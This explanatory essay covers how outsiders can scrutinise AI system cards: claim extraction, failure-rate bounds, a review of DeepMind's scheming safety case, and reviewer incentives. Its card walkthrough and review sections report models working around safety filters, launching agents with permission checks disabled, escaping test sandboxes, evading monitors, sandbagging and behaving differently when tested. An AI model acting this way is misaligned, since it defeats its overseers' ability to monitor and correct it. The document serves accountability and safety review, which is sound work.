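# How to give governments, independent reviewers, the public and rival labs stronger reasons to scrutinise AI system cards

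## What a system card is and why outside readers matter

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes what a new model can do, how the developer tested it for danger, what safeguards it has and which problems remain. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish cards or close equivalents for their most capable systems. Nearly all of these systems are large language models, which are programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, more recently, carry out long computing tasks with little supervision. Few people outside the companies can examine such a model before it goes on sale, so the card is usually the fullest public account of its risks.

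Developers write their own system cards, about products they want to sell. How much readers can rely on a card therefore depends partly on whether anyone outside the company reads it closely, checks what can be checked and has some way to hold the developer accountable for errors.

### One card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a fairly typical example. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is the generally available version and has extra filters that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

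Capability results take up about forty pages towards the back. They are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. The benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, law, health care and many other fields. A customer choosing between products will probably read these results first. The safety argument relies more on the dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether the model could help someone do catastrophic harm.

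Those tests start from thresholds that Anthropic set in advance, two of which cover chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new one. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, where human experts average 0.221. In a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, but Anthropic trusts that test so little that it plans to drop it. Specialists also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4.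 The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, though one chemist gave it 0.

Anthropic concludes that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, treats it as though it does, and judges with some uncertainty that it falls short of CB-2. No single number settles the matter, so the verdict depends on judgement, as one exercise shows. Anthropic and an outside partner, Frontier Design Group, paired biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Taken alone, these results suggest that the model can supply scarce expertise, which is close to what CB-2 describes. Anthropic bases its verdict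 on other observations, namely that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The verdict may well be right, but another reader could weigh the same evidence differently.

Behaviour tests concern what the model tends to do, rather than what it could do if asked. While monitoring the model's internal use, Anthropic found it working around safety filters and, more rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. It takes this control as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

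Other behaviour tests are set up to catch a model misbehaving. For the successor model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by getting out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1. That looks like a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

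The safeguards chapters cover the filters and how well they withstand attempts to defeat them. Anthropic reports no critical-severity "jailbreak" (a technique for getting past the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, and admits that the filters will block some harmless work. It says it ran most of the evaluations in-house. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this risk is low. Another partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated "low severity".

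All of this informs the release decision. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. In the same document, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low".

### Model cards, safety frameworks and audits

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are older and usually shorter than system cards. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists what they usually contain: intended uses, foreseeable misuses, performance across different groups of people, the data used for training and testing, and ethical caveats. Meta put forward system cards in 2022 to cover whole systems, in which several models may work together, because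 the same image classifier does different jobs in a tool that flags harmful posts and a tool that recommends posts.

Developers no longer distinguish between "model card" and "system card". Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on page 13 of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the document's change log. Google calls a short summary a "model card" and puts most of its safety evidence in a separate report.

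A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards each level of capability requires. A system card reports how one model measures up to that policy. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a "High" level of cybersecurity capability, roughly the point at which a model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was OpenAI's first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber evaluations. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, and it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It applied the High safeguards because it could not rule that out.

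Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess all its models together as of a given date (July 15 for the August 2026 report). Anthropic writes these about its own models too, so any question about scrutinising system cards also applies to them.

In an independent audit, the auditor decides what evidence is enough and signs the conclusion. The outside tests in a system card give evaluators less authority than that. Anthropic says its external evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but it makes both itself.

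### From voluntary practice to legal duty

Documentation of the first large language models was uneven. OpenAI attached a system card to its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, with findings from outside experts who had tested the model before release, but the report withheld the model's size, training data and methods. NTIA found that Meta's card for LLaMA broke down the training data by source, with percentages, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA complained that such differences make models hard to compare and leave readers unable to tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it.

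In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would publish a report with each significant new public model, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, define the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. Both sets of commitments were voluntary, but since 2026 California law has required the largest developers to disclose some of this information, alongside the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

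### Who writes a card, when it appears and how long it is

The company's own staff write the card, which normally appears on release day. Anthropic publishes one "alongside each model release". OpenAI said before launching GPT-6 Astra that it would publish details of the model's safety testing in the card at launch, and it did so on September 3, 2026. Outside readers therefore see the argument for release only after the company has acted on it.

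A system card can change after it is published. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that six days after publication, the company expanded the stated limitations of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On September 22, it corrected the scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone who read only the launch-day version saw less complete limitations and incorrect health scores. Smaller models may not get their own card. In October, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra instead of a separate card.

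System cards vary widely in length. The contents list for the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card runs to page 210, and the card for their June predecessors has 319 pages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages of model card and 217 of safety report for Google's most recent flagship. OpenAI's cards tend to be shorter. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called one stingy after reading Anthropic's "giant doorstops". At two minutes a page, 210 pages take seven hours to read, not counting time spent checking the claims.

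### The author's conflict of interest

The company that writes a system card benefits if readers conclude that the model is safe. Releasing the model brings in revenue and keeps the company level with its competitors. If the company finds unacceptable risk, it has to delay or restrict the product, and perhaps answer to a regulator. The same company chooses most of the tests, sets the pass marks, runs most of the evaluations and decides what the results mean. Even when everyone acts in good faith, people who have spent months building a model will tend to find a reassuring explanation of an odd result more persuasive than an outsider would.

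System cards do contain bad news. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage. Anthropic raised its own risk estimate in September. The developers deserve credit for these admissions, and some, such as the "High" designation for GPT-5.3-Codex, came with extra safeguards. But all of them accompanied models that the companies went on to release, so they are poor evidence of how a developer would report a result that was a reason not to release a model at all.

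The conflict is easier to see in how results are presented and in close calls. Mowshowitz found that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon sometimes with one earlier model and sometimes with another, so that the new model always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users.

A more serious dispute concerns whether Anthropic's models have sped up AI research enough to cross a risk threshold. In September Anthropic judged that they had not, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress attributable to AI. In November it reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. The objection is not conclusive, because METR's figure was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers that model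 reasonably close in capability. Still, the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below 2, and Anthropic made the judgment itself despite having the most to lose from crossing the threshold.

### Four groups of outsiders

Governments can pass laws that require developers to publish, and regulators with the right powers can demand the documents behind a claim and punish a false one. Some governments also have their own technical staff. Help Net Security reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, was among the organisations that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

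Independent reviewers include non-profits such as METR, academics, and bloggers who work through each card as it comes out. They have no model of their own to sell, and they can spend as long as they like on a single claim, ask the people who designed the test about it, or repeat the experiment. However, they cannot insist on seeing anything. The dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows how reviewers can complement each other. METR produced an estimate, and Mowshowitz, reading from outside, compared it with the card.

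Customers, investors, journalists and voters can withhold their business or trust. But few of them will read 200 pages on virology and sandbox escapes, and the cards are not written for them. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long model and system cards "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". The public's power therefore depends on someone else explaining technical faults in terms a buyer or a newspaper can use.

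Rival labs build similar models and run many of the same tests, so their researchers have a sense of which scores in a card are plausible. Labs already include some comparisons with rivals in their own cards. Anthropic mostly takes other developers' figures from published results, but it has run some of the evaluations itself. Rivals also have a motive to look for problems because they benefit when a competitor is embarrassed, though this is also a reason to doubt what they report. They are still the readers best placed to notice what a card leaves out, because they know which tests they ran on their own models and what they found.

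## How to check a system card, and how much of it can be checked

A reader can check a good deal of a system card from the published text alone, including whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the chapters agree with each other, and whether the tests are described well enough for someone else to repeat them. Other checks need the model itself, the people who designed the tests, or records that only the developer holds. It makes sense to do the easier checks first and list what is left.

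### Extracting the claims

System cards mix claims with background and method, so the reviewer begins by copying out every statement that someone could dispute. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-assisted research, has a strict version of this step, in which the auditor records each claim word for word, with its assumptions and scope, and may not choose whichever reading is easiest to verify.

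Readers can practise on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a short announcement of the two models that preceded Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that in an automated assessment, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping a user with misuse, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. It expects Fable 5's level to be similar because the underlying model is the same. To check these three claims, readers need a standard for "low", results from the same test run on both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and a reason to think that Fable's extra filters leave the behaviour unchanged.

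In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues identified the claims in the whole of OpenAI's GPT-5 card, published in August 2025. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, marked the claims, and a third expert helped them reach agreement. They found 74 claims in about 60 pages. From these, the team inferred 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet.

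Of the 74 claims on the list, 29 concerned a single requirement, on chemical and biological capabilities. The requirement that GPT-5 be fair was supported by only one benchmark, with no definition of fairness. The requirement on users' emotional dependency had no evidence, only a plan for future research. The annotators reconstructed the requirements themselves, and OpenAI might not recognise all of them, but a numbered list is much easier to argue about than 60 pages of prose.

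### Testing the argument

After listing the claims, the reviewer checks whether each conclusion follows from its evidence. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and what evidence connects the two?

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and extended its findings to Fable 5, the model it released to the public with filters. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when a prompt tripped a filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's inference probably still holds, because filters are unlikely to make a model more deceptive, but it depends on a premise that the announcement doesn't state.

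A valid argument can also start from a bad premise. A reviewer short of time should look hardest at the premises that support the most conclusions, and a diagram of the argument helps to find them. When Khuu and colleagues drew one for OpenAI's case on chemical and biological risk, safeguards accounted for half of the evidence. The chemical side rested on one threshold assessment and those safeguards, while the biological side had three further lines of argument. Anyone reviewing that card should therefore spend much of their time checking whether the safeguards work. A reviewer can cite published science that conflicts with a premise or, if nobody has done the relevant experiment, may be able to persuade someone to do it.

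### Other explanations, errors and the people who wrote the tests

Most test results have more than one possible explanation. A low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean that the model lacks the capability, but the testers may also have prompted it badly or used an earlier version, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that behaves well in a staged crisis may usually behave that way, or it may behave differently when a scenario looks staged. It may have learned to do whatever training rewards without acquiring the aim its developer intended. Its written reasoning may omit what led to its answer, and a model assigned to monitor a copy of itself may not report problems it detects. For each possibility, the reviewer asks what evidence the developer would have seen if it were true, and whether the developer looked for that evidence.

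A flat score can have a mundane explanation, such as the format of the test. In its card for o3, a model released in April 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as the older o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer to pick. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder one only after the card came out, so this was hardly concealment. Still, someone who read only the card would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting.

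The reviewer should send each section to whoever designed the test in it and ask how they interpret the result. Test designers are also well placed to notice when a developer has misreported their work. One day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic (2026) corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from Opus 4.6. Neither error seems material, meaning that it would change a reasonable reader's view of the model's risk, but a reviewer can find errors like these by comparing the card with its sources. Other easy checks are to compare the summary with the tables, see whether the developer uses the same earlier model for every comparison, and read the change log.

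### Writing up the review

The write-up should separate the claims that held up, those that failed and those the reviewer could not check, and give reasons, because the remedies differ. A developer can supply a missing sample size in one sentence, but checking a claim based on private transcripts requires a reviewer with access to them. A ranked list of fixes, with credit for the sections that are already good, gives the developer's staff something to act on.

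Reviewers should also disclose their own access, funding and ties to the developer. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside bodies from 0 to 2 on how fully they described the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how evaluators are selected and paid. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluations. But if a report doesn't describe the evaluators' time and access, a reader cannot tell whether they found no problems because there were none or because they had too little of either to find them.

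### What 300 clean runs establish

Many safety results are counts, and readers can easily make too much of a count of zero. Suppose a developer reports that its model attempted sabotage in none of 300 test runs. If the runs are independent and the true rate of attempts is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.99%, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n runs without a failure, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

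If a model passes 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. A model that fails once in a thousand uses has a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure. Readers cannot calculate a bound if the developer reports "no failures observed" without the number of runs.

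Before trusting even the 1%, the reader needs answers to several more questions:

- Were the runs really independent? If the developer ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model does the same thing every time it meets a given scenario, there are effectively 30 observations and the bound is about 10%.
- Do the tests resemble real use? The bound does not cover users who are trying to provoke a failure, or a model that behaves better when it suspects a test.
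- Did the developer test the version it released, with the same tools and safeguards?
- How good was the grading? If graders miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 2%.
- Did the developer leave anything out? Crashed runs and timeouts may contain the failures. Twenty sets of 300 runs, each with a true failure rate of 1%, will produce about one clean set by luck, so it also matters how many sets the developer ran.

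*Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for publishing records of AI agents' test runs, would answer part of the last question. Each score would come with a "drops manifest" listing the data, filters and exclusions used to calculate it. A reviewer could use the manifest to recalculate the score, though few readers would study it.

### How much outsiders can check

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, assessed whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with the claims. It scored each claim on a six-part rubric for reproducibility and found that only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the material behind the evaluation. Developers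 could often fix the first two by writing more carefully.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. It rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. In both samples only a minority of claims passed, but the 38% and the 21% are not directly comparable, because a claim can have decent support and still be impossible for an outsider to repeat. Both figures also depend on the choice of rubric and documents, and a claim that nobody can verify may still be true.

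Reed and colleagues looked more closely at a narrower subject, the reporting of benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. They used STREAM, a checklist they helped write, which lists what a developer should report about such a benchmark, including the number of questions, the exact version of the model and the scores of human experts. They applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting independently, then all three authors settled the differences, and each company had a chance to object.

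Of the 23 criteria in the tally, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but the reporting on any single test met far fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, full details of how testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, or a clear statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. The last omission is probably the most serious, because without that statement readers cannot tell whether the tests could have counted against the model. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual benchmarks, but did not say how they would combine into a verdict.

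Small omissions can also change how capable a model looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The reports are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

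*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newer analysis from the Norwegian research institute Simula, suggests that some obstacles remain. It compares that June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public could not use. Simula found similar practices across the industry. It judged Anthropic more informative than OpenAI and Google on comparisons between models and on contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. But it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, and had added a background safeguard that weakens the model on some advanced tasks without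 notifying the user.

When Simula published its analysis, nobody could repeat the tests because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down both models. Testing Fable 5 was awkward even while it was available, because most evaluators used the API, the interface through which other programs call the model, where a prompt that tripped a filter got a refusal. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to count the refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer. Counting refusals as failures may understate what Fable 5 can do, and letting Opus 4.8 answer gives a score for two models together. These evaluators could not test Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

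### A full review of one safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what a team can do with more time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Google DeepMind had published one intended to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

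DeepMind's argument has two steps. First, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running). Second, the tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both steps hold, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through misalignment.

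The reviewers began by defining severe harm, which DeepMind had not done. They set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. A misbehaving model would have far more ways to do damage if it were deployed across Google.

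To test the first step, they looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change got past ordinary controls.

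Knight Capital is a weaker example than CrowdStrike because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that anyone planning such a failure would still have to hide their intention. But DeepMind's argument also relied on the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and CrowdStrike is strong evidence against that. DeepMind had supported the premise with little more than a short analogy to the way companies oversee their employees.

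On the second step, Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim DeepMind needed to show, that the model lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and tools or accumulated context could give a deployed system abilities that the tested version lacked.

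They then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against important parts of the original. In the first, they challenge the reliance on behavioural tests. In the second, they dispute the comparison with human employees, arguing that AI systems work faster, produce more than people can review and can repeat the same mistake across many copies. In the third, they argue that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that builds and operates it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already require such evidence.

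Whether the review was fair depends partly on what DeepMind wanted the safety case to do. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the document for one or had published it as research. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft, but they had little other contact. The reviewers think that with more contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and listing some of the objections to it, which made their work easier.

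### Reviewing an alignment verdict

Verdicts on a model's behaviour are harder to review, because developers reach them by weighing many different kinds of test. For example, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. According to Simula, the card also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula says Anthropic reported this and other declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline, which it considers the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

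That charge is stronger for some results than for others. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic wrote that the models generally performed like their predecessors on its usage policy and user wellbeing. But it also reported "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the standing instructions in its chat product had largely dealt with them. That decline was therefore disclosed by the third page. The research-sabotage result is harder to reconcile with "low", though the two could both be true if Anthropic's assessment averages over many kinds of behaviour and the institute measured only one. The starting rate also matters, because a sevenfold rise from 10% would be alarming, but one from 0.1% would leave the rate under 1%.

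The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, had a broader complaint about the alignment conclusions in a 120-page document from Anthropic. Despite all its statistics and methodology, the best defence nostalgebraist could offer for these conclusions was that the company might have had other reasons that it never mentioned. One difficulty is that a sufficiently capable model can predict what a misaligned model would do, so the right prompt can make it act like one even if it would not do so by default. A reviewer who sees a model misbehave in a test has to ask whether it would misbehave by default or only because of the prompt, and whether the difference would matter once the model is in use.

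Later, in its August risk report, Anthropic attributed its higher estimate of alignment risk ("low" instead of "very low") to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. This supports both critics' view that an alignment assessment can miss things that matter, though Anthropic was not replying to them.

### What checking costs, and what AI can take over

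The DeepMind review took about four person-months: six people each worked roughly one day a week for three months. Developers release models faster than that. Anthropic published a card in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and another in September for their successors, and by November it was assessing Mythos 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, focuses on what changed since the previous card because cards of more than 200 pages now appear so often. That saves time, but reviewers could easily miss an error carried over from one card to the next.

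A less ambitious review takes much less work. Khuu and colleagues needed about ten hours of meetings over three weeks to agree on the claims in the GPT-5 card, on top of the annotators' own reading. Barrett and colleagues found that their first independent read-through had already raised many of the doubts they later developed, especially among members with more experience of AI and safety assurance. So an experienced reader could probably write a useful critique in days. But nobody has all the expertise a whole card requires. The DeepMind team covered safety engineering, machine learning, evaluations and governance, and would still have needed a virologist for most of the biological tests. Reading a card takes no special computing, but repeating the most demanding benchmarks can require a budget few outsiders have.

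AI can make some of this checking easier. The LessWrong review advises confused readers to ask Fable, Opus or Sol. This is reasonable for explaining a term, but less so for judging Anthropic's claims, since Fable and Opus are Anthropic models (Sol is OpenAI's). *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes CrossAudit, a system in which one AI model writes files and another audits them. CrossAudit will not run if the user has named the same company as the supplier of both models. Reviewers could sensibly follow the same rule and check a system card with another company's model.

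The reliability of automated checks is another problem. A check for whether a figure in the text matches the table will find only that error. An AI model can look for problems that nobody specified in advance, but *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* identifies this as the part of the system whose limits are least known. *CLAIMCHECK*, a dataset built from reviews of machine-learning papers, starts from a similar difficulty. Language models can write plausible reviews, but it is hard to ensure that their criticisms are sound and address the paper's claims. Khuu and colleagues extracted claims by hand because they expected an AI to invent some and miss the finer distinctions.

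For now, AI is best suited to drafting the list of claims, comparing versions of a card, checking the arithmetic and rerunning public tests. A person should confirm each claim against the original text and decide what it means. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* points out that even a formal mathematical proof does not establish that the statement proved is the one its author intended. Its framework stops the audit at any critical discrepancy until a human decides what to do. AI also cannot make up for missing evidence, such as transcripts the developer has not released.

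## Why outsiders check too little

An experienced reader can probably write a useful critique of a system card in days, but only a small number of academics, non-profits and bloggers seem to do it. The main reason is that whoever checks a card spends all the time and money, while the benefit of correcting it goes to everyone the model might harm.

### A payoff test

A review is worth the reviewer's while if

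p × q × b > c

Here p is the chance that the review finds a material error, and q is the chance that the finding leads to a change, such as a corrected card, a stronger safeguard or a delayed release. The reviewer's share of the resulting benefit, in dollars, is b. The reviewer's cost, c, includes time, computing and any access or goodwill lost by criticising the developer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a review has a 20% chance of finding a material error, a finding has a 10% chance of changing anything, and a change would be worth $10 million to society. The review is then worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $200,000, to society. It costs $60,000, so someone ought to do it. But if the reviewer gets only 5% of the benefit, a change is worth $500,000 to them, and their expected gain from the review is just $10,000. A reviewer who has to cover the cost and cares only about their own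 return won't do it.

The table below applies some remedies to the same invented case. One is a prize, r, for each confirmed error. The reviewer wins it whether or not the finding changes anything, so the test becomes p × (q × b + r) > c.

| Remedy | Reviewer's expected gain | Reviewer's cost | Does the review happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Double q to 0.2 | $20,000 | $60,000 | No |
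| Halve the cost | $10,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Double q and halve the cost | $20,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Pay $300,000 per confirmed error | $70,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

Doubling q achieves little because the reviewer's expected gain was so small. q would have to reach 0.6 for the reviewer to break even. A regulator that can order corrections might give findings that much force, but a blogger probably couldn't. The $300,000 prize adds $60,000 to the expected gain because the reviewer has a one-in-five chance of winning it, and a prize of $250,000 would be just enough to break even. Even then, four out of five reviewers would spend $60,000 and win nothing, so someone without savings might need payment in advance. A careful reviewer who finds no errors also wins nothing, though readers would benefit from knowing the result.

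People also have motives that this calculation leaves out. Someone who values the public's benefit as much as their own would compare the full $200,000 with the $60,000 and go ahead, which may be why some non-profits and bloggers review cards at all. Others gain readers by reviewing cards. A newsletter writer like Zvi Mowshowitz, who mentions in *AI #176 Part 2* that he covered the GPT-5.6 system card on June 28, can benefit from a review even if it finds no errors and the developer ignores it.

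Readers do not always reward checking. *Against credulous AI hype* complains that the podcaster Rob Wiblin largely restated Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos with little analysis of his own. Wiblin reported that Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into an effective attack 72% of the time, against 1% for Opus 4.6. The essay objects that Anthropic had tested the models on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's critical defences. The gap between the models may still be real, but the 72% doesn't show how often Mythos would succeed against a fully defended browser. Repeating the figure takes a minute, but finding out what it means requires reading about the test. If articles that skip this reading attract about as many readers, writers have little reason to do it.

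### The free-rider problem

Suppose 20 organisations would each get 5% of the $10 million benefit. If one of them reviews the card, each can expect to gain $10,000, but the reviewer pays $60,000. If they split the bill, each pays $3,000 for the same expected gain. All of them would then be better off than with no review, but each would do better still by letting the other 19 pay, because a corrected card or a stronger safeguard also protects those who don't contribute. This is the free-rider problem, in which too few people do a job because everyone gains from it but only the person who does it pays.

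The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the problem tends to get worse as a group grows, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks. The job is more likely to get done if one member has enough at stake to pay for it alone. In the invented case, that member would need a 30% share. Probably no outsider has a share close to that in checking a claim about biological weapons, because the potential victims are the general public.

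A hospital group that is about to buy a model might have enough at stake to check the health benchmark score on its system card, but it would have little reason to publish what it found. If it found an error, it could buy another product or negotiate a lower price. Other hospitals would not learn of the error, and the card would be no more reliable for anyone else.

Free riding is also hard to notice. If thousands of people download a card and nobody reports an error, each may assume that the others have checked it. Readers can't tell whether nobody checked the card or someone checked it thoroughly and found no errors. That is another reason for reviewers to list the claims that held up.

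### Routine inspection and waiting for complaints

A government that wants more checking can send its own staff to look for problems or make it easier for other people to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, calls these approaches "police patrols" and "fire alarms" in its account of how the US Congress supervises government agencies. On patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. With fire alarms, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy.

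McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend time examining conduct that troubles nobody. Complaints direct their attention to problems that matter to voters, and the people complaining do much of the work of finding those problems. Legislators who seemed to neglect oversight could therefore have been choosing a sensible method of doing it.

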